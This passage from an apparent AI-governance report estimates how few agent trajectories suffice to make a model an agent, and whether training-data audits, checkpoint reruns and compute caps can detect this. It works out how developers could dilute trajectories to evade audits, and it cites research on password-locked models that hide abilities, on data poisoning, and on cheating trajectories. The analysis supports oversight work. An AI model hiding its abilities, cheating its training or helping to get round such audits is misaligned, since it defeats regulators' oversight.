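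Useful knowledge can also come from data other than trajectories. *SPT* (2026) mid-trained models on general text mixed with descriptions of reusable workflows, called skills in the paper. With the number of tokens fixed, mixtures with 20% to 50% skill data produced better agents than skill data alone or general text alone, for both collections of general text tested. An audit that searched only for trajectories could easily miss such data.

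The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps. Its starting model already understood screens well but was weak at carrying out several steps in a row. The developers cut the screen-understanding data, which shrank the corpus for continued pretraining by about 40%. They also quadrupled the share of trajectories in that corpus and doubled their share in the fine-tuning data. Screen understanding stayed about the same overall, so the model needed little extra data for an ability it already had. The task success rate rose only from 70.8% to 71.9%, although the smaller corpus contained about 2.4 times as many trajectory tokens.

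### How high the target is

GPT-2 learned to complete 40% of ALFWorld's household tasks from 42 demonstrations, while a far larger coding model needed 491 demonstrations to fix one bug in five. ALFWorld's tasks are short and use few commands, so they are much easier than repairing software.

Parts of the same skill also need different amounts of data. Han measured what share of the relevant files a model named in its first response to a software issue. The share was 57% with no training, 68% after 500 random trajectories and 65% after 1,000, so this part of the skill had stopped improving. Commands that software could run were still rare after 1,000 trajectories and became common only after 2,000.

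The cost law that Shen and colleagues fitted to SERA makes the effect of the target explicit. Solving it for the cost gives

x* = (a / (c − y*))^(1/b)

y* is the target resolve rate, and x* is the cost of reaching it in thousands of dollars, which is proportional to the number of trajectories. With a ceiling c of about 70% and b of about 0.12, halving the distance between the target and the ceiling takes roughly 300 times as much data. The law is uncertain outside the measured range, but the amount of data needed also rises steeply within that range, where going from 33.5% to 46.6% took 40 times as many trajectories.

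### How well the trajectories match the test

The match between training and test explains much of LIMI's result. GLM-4.5 gained 28.4 points on AgencyBench when tested in the same environment as the training trajectories, but only one to four points on average on other benchmarks.

SERA's experiments on single codebases measure this effect more directly. A model trained on 8,000 Django trajectories resolved 52.2% of Django issues, while one trained on 10,000 trajectories from many projects resolved 45.6%.

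The tools also need the same format in training and in use. Shen and colleagues trained SERA in SWE-agent. To let people use it in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, they had to write a program that translates tool names, file paths and the layout of directory listings between the two. When details did not match, the model could get stuck checking edits it had already made correctly. It also tried to call a "submit" tool that exists in SWE-agent but not in Claude Code.

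Matching cannot explain the Kimi-Dev gap, because every version of the model had the same advantage. But matching does mean that most figures in the table underestimate how much data a general agent would need, as it would have to use unfamiliar tools.

### Which model wrote the trajectories

The teacher model that writes the trajectories can change the sufficient amount more than tenfold. Qwen 3-32B resolved 30.0% of issues after training on 4,776 SERA trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but 33.5% after training on 400 from GLM-4.5-Air, which writes longer reasoning.

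A stronger teacher model does not always train a better student. GLM-4.6 resolves 60.8% of issues and GLM-4.5-Air resolves 50.5%, but Qwen3-32B scored almost the same after training on 16,000 trajectories from either one (47.1% and 46.6%, respectively). Qwen3-8B scored 31.7% with both. Shen and colleagues found that the stronger teacher helped mainly with the largest datasets.

The way developers prepare the trajectories also matters. Many trajectories are too long for the student model, so developers cut off the end. Shen and colleagues trained on 3,000 trajectories prepared in three ways. Trajectories that fitted without cutting gave a resolve rate of 40.6%, a random selection of cut ones gave 37.5%, and cut ones that had lost only their last few steps gave 43.0%. SERA's scaling experiment needed 4,200 to 7,400 trajectories to reach about 43%. Careful selection can therefore make up for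 having fewer trajectories, as LIMI's developers argue, though here it replaced perhaps half the data.

### A few dozen good examples, or more and more data

Xiao and colleagues argue that a few dozen well-chosen demonstrations can make a capable agent, but in the experiments with coding models, performance was still improving at thousands of trajectories. Researchers have similarly disagreed about fine-tuning in general. LIMA's claim that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and abilities became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving through extensive fine-tuning.

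Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, offer a way to state both positions precisely. They define the complexity of a task T, for a model with weights θ, as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, using θ, is at least δ }

In words, this is the length of the shortest program P that can use the model to reach a score of δ. The program may contain a prompt, some changed weights, or training examples and the code that fine-tunes the model on them. A set of trajectories sufficient for a given score therefore puts an upper limit on the information the model lacked. The examples mostly elicit a skill the model already has if the shortest program is tiny, and confer a new one if it is very long. This difference is a matter of degree and depends on δ as well as the model.

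Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated these program lengths for mathematics, translation and instruction following, using open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On some of these tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. Models that had only been pretrained could also do well, but typically needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores. Models that had also gone through later training stages reached the same scores with programs several orders of magnitude shorter.

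They did not test any agent tasks, but the Kimi-Dev results show the same pattern, with a smaller saving of about 50 times. By this measure, LIMI's dataset is larger than the number 78 suggests. It contains about 13 megabytes of text before compression, assuming four characters per token.

Both sides can be right because their claims are about different points on the same curve of score against number of trajectories. Kimi-Dev's final model needed at most 100 trajectories to resolve about 38% of issues, and training on 5,016 raised that rate by about ten percentage points. The table does not support LIMI's more general claim that autonomy does not come from abundant data.

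*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) gives direct evidence that a few examples can elicit a skill. Researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password, and fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover it. GPT-4o's large gain on AppWorld from examples in the prompt is another clear case, because the model's weights did not change.

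For weaker models, the evidence suggests more that training adds skill than that it brings out skill the model already had. Shen and colleagues report that a version of Qwen3-8B trained by other researchers with reinforcement learning resolved 9.4% of issues, against 31.7% for the version trained on a teacher's trajectories. If the model had already had the skill, reinforcement learning should have brought out more of it, although that run may have been too short or poorly tuned. Similarly, when Pan and colleagues added their fine-tuned model's own successes to its training data, its score fell, whereas GLM-4.6 improved slightly when trained on trajectories it had written itself. A model can supply its own examples only if it can already do the task, and otherwise it needs a teacher's.

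### Biases in the published record

Researchers tend to choose starting models that will do well. The LIMI paper presents its gains on GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.5-Air as evidence of "architectural robustness", although both models come from the same family. The much smaller gains for Qwen3 are on the model card, not in the paper. Shen and colleagues picked Qwen 3-32B partly for its tool calling, and they warn that their findings may not hold outside the Qwen and GLM families.

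Scores are also hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. Devstral-Small-2, an open coding model, resolved 50.0% of SWE-bench Verified with a context of 32,000 tokens, 59.1% with 64,000 and 68.0% with 256,000. This 18-point spread is larger than the gain from several of the training sets in the table. Scores also vary randomly between runs. Shen and colleagues ran each experiment three times, and in one case one way of cutting trajectories did better in two runs and another did better in the third. They note that many published results rest on a single run.

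A paper showing that 80 trajectories had no effect would be hard to publish, so some failures have probably gone unreported. The known failures are side results in papers with a positive main finding. For example, FireAct reports that Llama models could not learn from 100 or 200 trajectories. Underreporting makes the sufficient amount look smaller than it usually is.

Published amounts can also be too high, because few groups try hard to get the most from a tiny dataset, the way LM-BUTLER's developers did by making many passes over it. A developer trying to evade an audit by keeping the number of trajectories low would have a strong reason to search for the best training recipe, and might need fewer than any published experiment suggests.

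### Three ranges

The ranges below are for resolving about a third of SWE-bench Verified, a level several experiments reached or nearly reached. They include only the trajectories a developer adds to the starting model.

| Starting model | Sufficient amount | How firm |
|---|---|---|
| Had earlier agent training | 0 to about 400 | Fairly firm |
| Had related non-agentic training | About 100 to 3,000 | Upper end fairly firm, lower end weak |
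| Had neither | About 700 to 5,000, possibly more for small models | Weak |

For models with earlier agent training, the sufficient amount can be zero, since GLM-4.6 resolves 60.8% of issues with no added trajectories. The upper end is SERA's 400 trajectories, which gave consistent results over three runs. That figure assumes a good teacher, since the same model resolved less than a third of issues after training on 4,776 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

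For models with related non-agentic training, the upper end of the range comes from several groups that all started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which was trained on a great deal of code but, as far as anyone has reported, few or no agent trajectories. It reached 31.2% with 704 trajectories from one source and 34.4% with 3,321 from another. The lower end comes from Kimi-Dev alone, whose mid-training included about 10 billion tokens of simulated agent work. Without those tokens, it might have needed several times as many trajectories, or hardly any more.

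The range for models with neither kind of training is mostly inferred. Its upper end comes from Kimi-Dev's pretrained-only model, which reached about 38% with 5,016 trajectories and may have passed a third with fewer. The lower end assumes that a general model needs at least as many trajectories as a coding model needed with SWE-Playground's data. None of the experiments in the table brought a small general model to this level.

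All three ranges apply to software repair. Narrower tasks can take far less data, as with the 42 demonstrations for ALFWorld. No experiment in the table measures how many trajectories a model needs to work reliably across many kinds of task with tools it has never seen, the skill a tools-only rule is meant to prevent.

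## The smallest share an audit must be able to detect

An audit's detection target is the threshold share, which in symbols is

s = n* / N

where n* is the sufficient amount and N is the size of the audited data, both in examples or both in tokens. Suppose the auditor receives a fine-tuning set of 1,000,000 examples averaging 1,000 tokens, or a billion tokens in all. The table gives the share for four amounts from the experiments, in that set and in a pretraining corpus of 15 trillion tokens.

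| Experiment | Trajectories | Share of 1 million examples | Tokens | Share of 1 billion tokens | Parts per million of 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMI | 78 | 0.0078% | 3.3 million | 0.33% | 0.22 |
| Kimi-Dev, final model | 100 | 0.01% | Up to 6.4 million | Up to 0.64% | Up to 0.43 |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 0.049% | 9 million | 0.9% | 0.6 |
| Kimi-Dev, pretrained-only model | 5,016 | 0.5% | Up to 321 million | Up to 32% | Up to 21 |

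The models in the two Kimi-Dev rows reach the same level of skill, but one share is 50 times the other. An auditor who doesn't know which model the developer started from has to plan for the smaller share.

Whether the share is measured in examples or tokens matters almost as much. LIMI's trajectories average 42,400 tokens, so their share of the tokens is 42 times their share of the examples. Tokens are also the more reliable measure, because a developer can change the number of examples by joining several trajectories into one record or splitting one into several, while the number of tokens stays about the same.

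A corpus of 15 trillion tokens is no longer unusually large. *IQuest-Q1* (2026) describes an open 320-billion-parameter model built for command-line work. It was trained on 29 trillion tokens before fine-tuning, and its supervised fine-tuning used at least another 290 billion. LIMI's data would be 0.11 parts per million of the 29 trillion and 11 parts per million of the 290 billion.

### Choosing what to divide by

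LIMI, Kimi-Dev and SWE-Gym all trained on trajectories in a separate stage. Trajectories make up 100% of the data in that stage, so an auditor who opens the file will see them at once. The tiny shares in the table appear only when a developer mixes the trajectories with other data, or when the auditor receives the data from several stages combined.

An auditor has the best chance of detecting agent trajectories when auditing a single stage, but the developer can easily dilute them with ordinary examples. Adding a million such examples to LIMI's 78 trajectories lowers the trajectories' share to 0.0078% and makes the stage about 300 times longer in tokens. That is about a billion tokens, only about a third of one percent of what IQuest Research used for fine-tuning. Most commercial developers would include the ordinary examples anyway.

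The missing dilution experiment would show whether the trajectories still work in such a mixture. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a near-constant number of documents can plant a behaviour in a model whatever the size of the corpus. Agentic skill is much more complex than a planted behaviour, so it may not follow the same rule. If it does, a developer can make the share as small as they like by adding other data, without collecting more trajectories.

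An audit of the whole recipe makes N as large as possible and the share as small as possible. It also covers data that an audit of fine-tuning alone would miss, such as the 10 billion tokens of simulated agent work in Kimi-Dev's mid-training. Those would make up about 0.07% of 15 trillion tokens, or 3,000 times LIMI's share. A better audit would cover every stage but calculate the share within each one. For that, the auditor needs the developer to state which data went into each stage and how often the training code sampled it.

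Once a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it. These later runs are the hardest to audit because the auditor first has to find out that they took place. The usual sign of a training run is the computing it uses. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. One pass over LIMI's data with GLM-4.5 takes about 7 × 10^18 operations, even if all 355 billion parameters take part. The largest Kimi-Dev run, with a budget of 403 million tokens, takes about 1.7 × 10^20.

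Proposals for international monitoring target far larger runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes monitoring large training runs as a proxy for dangerous development, because people understand the dangers too poorly to ban such development directly. It first excludes hardware that could not support a large run, such as personal computers.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and verify the limits by tracking AI chips and how they are used. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, gives the thresholds in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*. Monitoring would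 start at 10^22 operations. A developer could make 1,400 passes over LIMI's data, or repeat the largest Kimi-Dev run 57 times, before reaching that level. MIRI would also let people keep using models from before the agreement and continue training them up to a separate limit, so existing agents would stay in circulation.

### Finding 78 trajectories in a million examples

An auditor who can't read everything can draw examples at random. If a share s of the examples are trajectories, the chance that n draws miss all of them is (1 − s)^n. To bring that chance down to 5%, the auditor needs

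n ≈ ln(20) / s ≈ 3 / s

draws. For the million-example set, that is about 38,000 draws to find one of 78 trajectories, 30,000 for 100, 6,100 for 491 and 600 for 5,016. At a minute per example, 38,000 draws would take one person about four months.

Sampling by tokens takes far fewer draws. The auditor picks a random position in the billion tokens and reads the whole record around it, so long records are more likely to come up. LIMI's trajectories are 0.33% of the tokens, so about 900 draws are enough to find one. The advantage disappears at the scale of pretraining, where finding one of the same 78 trajectories in 15 trillion tokens would take about 14 million draws.

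Software can scan the whole set instead. Suppose it detects every trajectory but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary examples. In the million-example set, it would return about 1,000 false hits and 78 true ones. Checking each hit for five minutes would take about 90 hours, which is tedious but possible. In a corpus of 15 billion web documents, the same software would return 15 million false hits. If that corpus also contained 78 trajectories, the software would need a false-positive rate of about one in 200 million to return equal numbers of false and true hits.

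The 0.1% may be optimistic even for a fine-tuning set, because much permitted data looks like agent work, such as single tool calls, mathematics problems solved with a calculator, and a programmer's commit history. If a tenth of the million examples were like this and the software misjudged one in 50 of them, that would add 2,000 false hits. The software would also miss trajectories that a developer had rewritten as reading exercises or questions and answers.

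True hits may also be accidental, because many agents' logs are now public and a corpus may contain genuine trajectories that the developer never chose to include. A regulator could allow a certain number of these, but allowing 100 would let through all of LIMI's data, and allowing none would penalise developers for careless web scraping. This is a reason to be strict about fine-tuning data, which developers select on purpose, and more lenient about pretraining data.

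### Checking that it is the right dataset

This arithmetic assumes that the auditor has the data the model was trained on. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that a clean dataset is weak evidence, because the developer may have used a different one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes the general task as a problem between a "Verifier" and a "Prover". It looks for the smallest set of checkable actions the Verifier can demand that will reveal a violation with high probability.

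One such action is to provide a proof that links the data to the finished model. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) sketches a protocol that would let developers prove properties of their training data. The protocol can't reveal a model that its developer never disclosed, so it wouldn't detect an undisclosed 78-trajectory run.

Another method is to repeat part of the training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how a verifier can pick two neighbouring checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and rerun the steps between them. If the declared data doesn't turn the earlier copy into the later one, the declaration is false.

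Small amounts are hard to detect here too. If a run has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints and the developer used undeclared trajectories in only one, a verifier who reruns 30 random stretches has a 3% chance of picking that one, and would need to rerun 950 for a 95% chance. Always including the last few stretches would help, since a developer worried about dilution would put the trajectories there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* adds that researchers have done little testing of such methods, and that the method doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the model produces the data as it trains.

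AI chips might one day supply some of this evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests designing chips to issue certificates about the work they do. A certificate might distinguish pretraining from later stages, or confirm whether a dataset contains high-risk material such as data relevant to building weapons. Knowing the stage would be more useful for a trajectory audit, because the auditor could then require a separate calculation for each stage.

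### What current rules require

No current rule requires developers to report agent trajectories, but two official documents show how much detail regulators ask for about training data.

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of what it was trained on. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) implements this duty. It began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

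The summary must cover every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, which is the right scope for a trajectory audit. The detail is much too coarse for one:

- **Size.** The developer ticks one of three boxes for text: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. "Dynamic datasets" may stay out of the estimate, a phrase that could cover the trajectories a model writes during reinforcement learning.
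- **Public datasets.** The developer must name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of its type used in training, and may describe the rest in general terms.
- **Websites.** The developer lists the top 10% of scraped domains by amount of content. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.
- **Synthetic data.** The developer states whether it trained the model on the output of other AI models, and names those models.
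- **Proportions.** Developers don't have to disclose the exact mix of sources.

The 3% threshold is 385 times LIMI's share of the million examples and about nine times its share of the tokens. In practice the gap can be far wider. If a developer trained on 15 trillion tokens of public datasets, a single dataset would need 450 billion tokens to reach 3%. The public SWE-smith trajectories that Moonshot AI used for Kimi-Dev contain at most 321 million tokens, about 1/1,400 of that amount.

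The result changes if someone else does the fine-tuning. A company that modifies an existing model and becomes its legal provider has to report only the data it added. If it added only the SWE-smith trajectories, they would make up all the public data it reports, and it would have to name the dataset and link to it. But not every modification makes a company the provider, and a few hours of fine-tuning probably would not.

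A summary for LIMI would also reveal little. It would list GLM-4.5 as the original model, tick the box for under a billion tokens and name GPT-5 as a source of synthetic data. Summaries for many ordinary chat assistants would have nearly the same entries. The mandatory part covers only training data, so it excludes examples in a prompt library, such as GPT-4o's for AppWorld.

The template's main purpose is to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, so none of this is a defect. The European Commission weighed their interests against the protection of trade secrets, and its AI Office will not check whether a developer used particular content. A regulator who wanted a trajectory audit could keep the template's scope and add one question about how many tokens of tool-use records each stage contains.

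A Chinese standard does involve sampling. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), in effect since November 2025, describes how to check the training data of generative AI services for illegal and "unhealthy" content, such as incitement, discrimination and privacy violations. An assessor reads at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software then checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.

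If trajectories counted as unacceptable content under the same procedure, 78 in a million examples would almost certainly pass. The 4,000 items would include no trajectories 73% of the time, and the standard tolerates 160 bad items. The software check would probably find about eight in 100,000 examples, when 2,000 would be acceptable. Even 5,016 trajectories would pass both checks. The procedure is designed to keep bad material below a few percent, so it can't exclude material that is effective at a hundredth of a percent.

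Two other provisions in the standard are closer to what a trajectory audit needs. Developers must sample each source before using it and reject the source if more than 5% of its content is bad. Since a single open dataset counts as a source, a downloaded set of trajectories would fail, however small its share of the training data. For data that people label to teach a model particular tasks, developers must sample each batch and discard the whole batch if they find illegal or unhealthy content. Both provisions make N smaller, but a developer that generates its own trajectories could still spread them among other sources and batches.

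### The case that data audits cannot bind

The strongest argument against the audit is that anyone can already download agents such as GLM-4.6, for which n* is zero and the threshold share is therefore also zero. The conclusion hardly changes for starting models that are not yet agents, because a permitted coding assistant may need only 100 trajectories to become an agent, and a reinforcement learning run starts with no trajectories in its dataset.

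Researchers who want to build non-agentic AI don't rely on training data alone either. Bengio and colleagues constrain two of the three pillars of agency in Scientist AI to leave a safety margin, and consider how someone might modify the system into an agent.

On this view, regulators should test models instead of reading datasets:

- **Starting models.** An inspector would run the model in a good scaffold, fine-tune it on a few hundred trajectories and treat the result as the model's real level of agentic skill. This would put Aguirre's test for passive systems into practice.
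- **Reinforcement learning.** The inspector would examine the tasks and the scoring programs, which exist before training begins, and repeat the skill test at checkpoints.
- **Finished systems.** Controls would apply to what the model can reach: which tools the operator connects, what permissions they carry and how long the system may run without a person.

The audit fails because so few trajectories are enough to make an agent, and the starting-model test is cheap for the same reason. SERA made an agent from 400 trajectories for $75, so an inspector can test for this at the same price.

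This argument lacks evidence about general agents, because the small amounts of data that proved sufficient were for narrower skills. A model that fixes a third of Python bugs after training on 400 trajectories is an agent, but it is far from the autonomous general system that worries Aguirre or Bengio, and a strict regulator could reasonably ignore it.

### The case that they can bind against the strongest agents

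The opposing argument accepts all of this for weak and narrow agents, but holds that highly capable agents still need training on a very large scale, which is hard to hide. *IQuest-Q1* is a good recent example. For mid-training, IQuest Research turned code repositories into more than a million containers, each with a task an agent could carry out. It ran an agent on every one and kept the valid, complete trajectories.

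After fine-tuning the model on 290 billion tokens, the group trained it by reinforcement learning in several versions of Claude Code and Codex, the coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. The group then trained a single model to combine the skills of four specialised ones.

The group doesn't give the number or length of the trajectories it kept. A million trajectories averaging 20,000 tokens would total 20 billion tokens, or about 0.07% of the 29 trillion. That is roughly 6,000 times LIMI's share of the same total. An auditor sampling by tokens would need about 4,300 draws to find one of the million, compared with about 26 million draws to find one of LIMI's 78.

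Even after this much training, the model was well short of the best. It scored 57.5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of software work, compared with 79.2 for Claude Opus 5. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests long command-line tasks, it scored 22.7 compared with 53.9. Anthropic does not publish its training mixture, so we can't tell from these scores what it would take to close the gap, but the gap is consistent with the diminishing returns in SERA's results.

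The paper also gives a rare measurement of the data and processor time used to adapt a model to unfamiliar tools. The model handled the tool formats it knew but made 35 errors in one long task by using the wrong names and parameters. An agent built on IQuest-Q1 traced the failures across 6,054 tool calls and found that the training data leaned heavily towards a single format. The group approved a further training run on more varied formats, which used 2.35 billion tokens and 938.7 hours of processor time. Fixing this one weakness in an already capable agent used about 700 times as many tokens as LIMI's dataset contains. The group reports no scores from before and after, so the repair may have needed less data or may not have fully worked.

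This is evidence of how much data developers use, which can be far more than they need. IQuest Research had no reason to look for the smallest sufficient amount, and *IQuest-Q1* does not compare the full recipe with a smaller one. A group with a strong reason to use little data might get similar results with a tenth of the data, but that share would still be more than 600 times LIMI's.

On this view, audits of training data are worthwhile, but only as part of a system that also covers other stages:

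- **Starting models.** The inspector would have to establish where the model came from and whether an earlier stage already included large amounts of agent data. IQuest Research tracks its model's progress during mid-training by measuring how well it predicts held-out agent trajectories, and an inspector could run the same test. Since such measures proved unreliable for NVIDIA, a good score should lead to a closer look, not a verdict.
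- **Reinforcement learning.** The developer would have to keep the trajectories the model writes and let the inspector sample them. IQuest Research already checks its trajectories with automatic rules and language-model graders, to remove attempts that cheat, so checks on this scale are practical.
- **Finished systems.** Capability tests would decide which models are strong enough for the rule to cover. If a model performs far better as an agent than its declared data would explain, the inspector has grounds to look for undeclared data.

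The inspector would need records from the whole training process, as IQuest Research's method of combining its four specialised models shows. The final model wrote its own attempts, and the specialised models only scored them, token by token. The final model's training data would therefore contain none of the specialists' trajectories, although much of what it learned came from those trajectories.

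A limit on computing would also catch a developer at this scale, perhaps more easily. By the same rule of thumb, counting only the 15 billion parameters active for each token, IQuest-Q1's first 29 trillion tokens took about 2.6 × 10^24 operations. MIRI would prohibit new training runs above 10^24 operations, which it estimates cost around a million dollars, so under that limit the run would be illegal whatever the data contained.

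Data audits have an advantage over a cap on computing only for enforcing a tools-only rule. A cap treats models that answer questions the same as models that act, whereas auditors could in principle allow the 29 trillion tokens and reject the million agent runs.

That advantage lasts only as long as the weights stay private. IQuest Research has published its model, so the next developer can start with a capable agent and need no trajectories. To keep the benefit of auditing the original training, a regulator would also have to control the release of weights.
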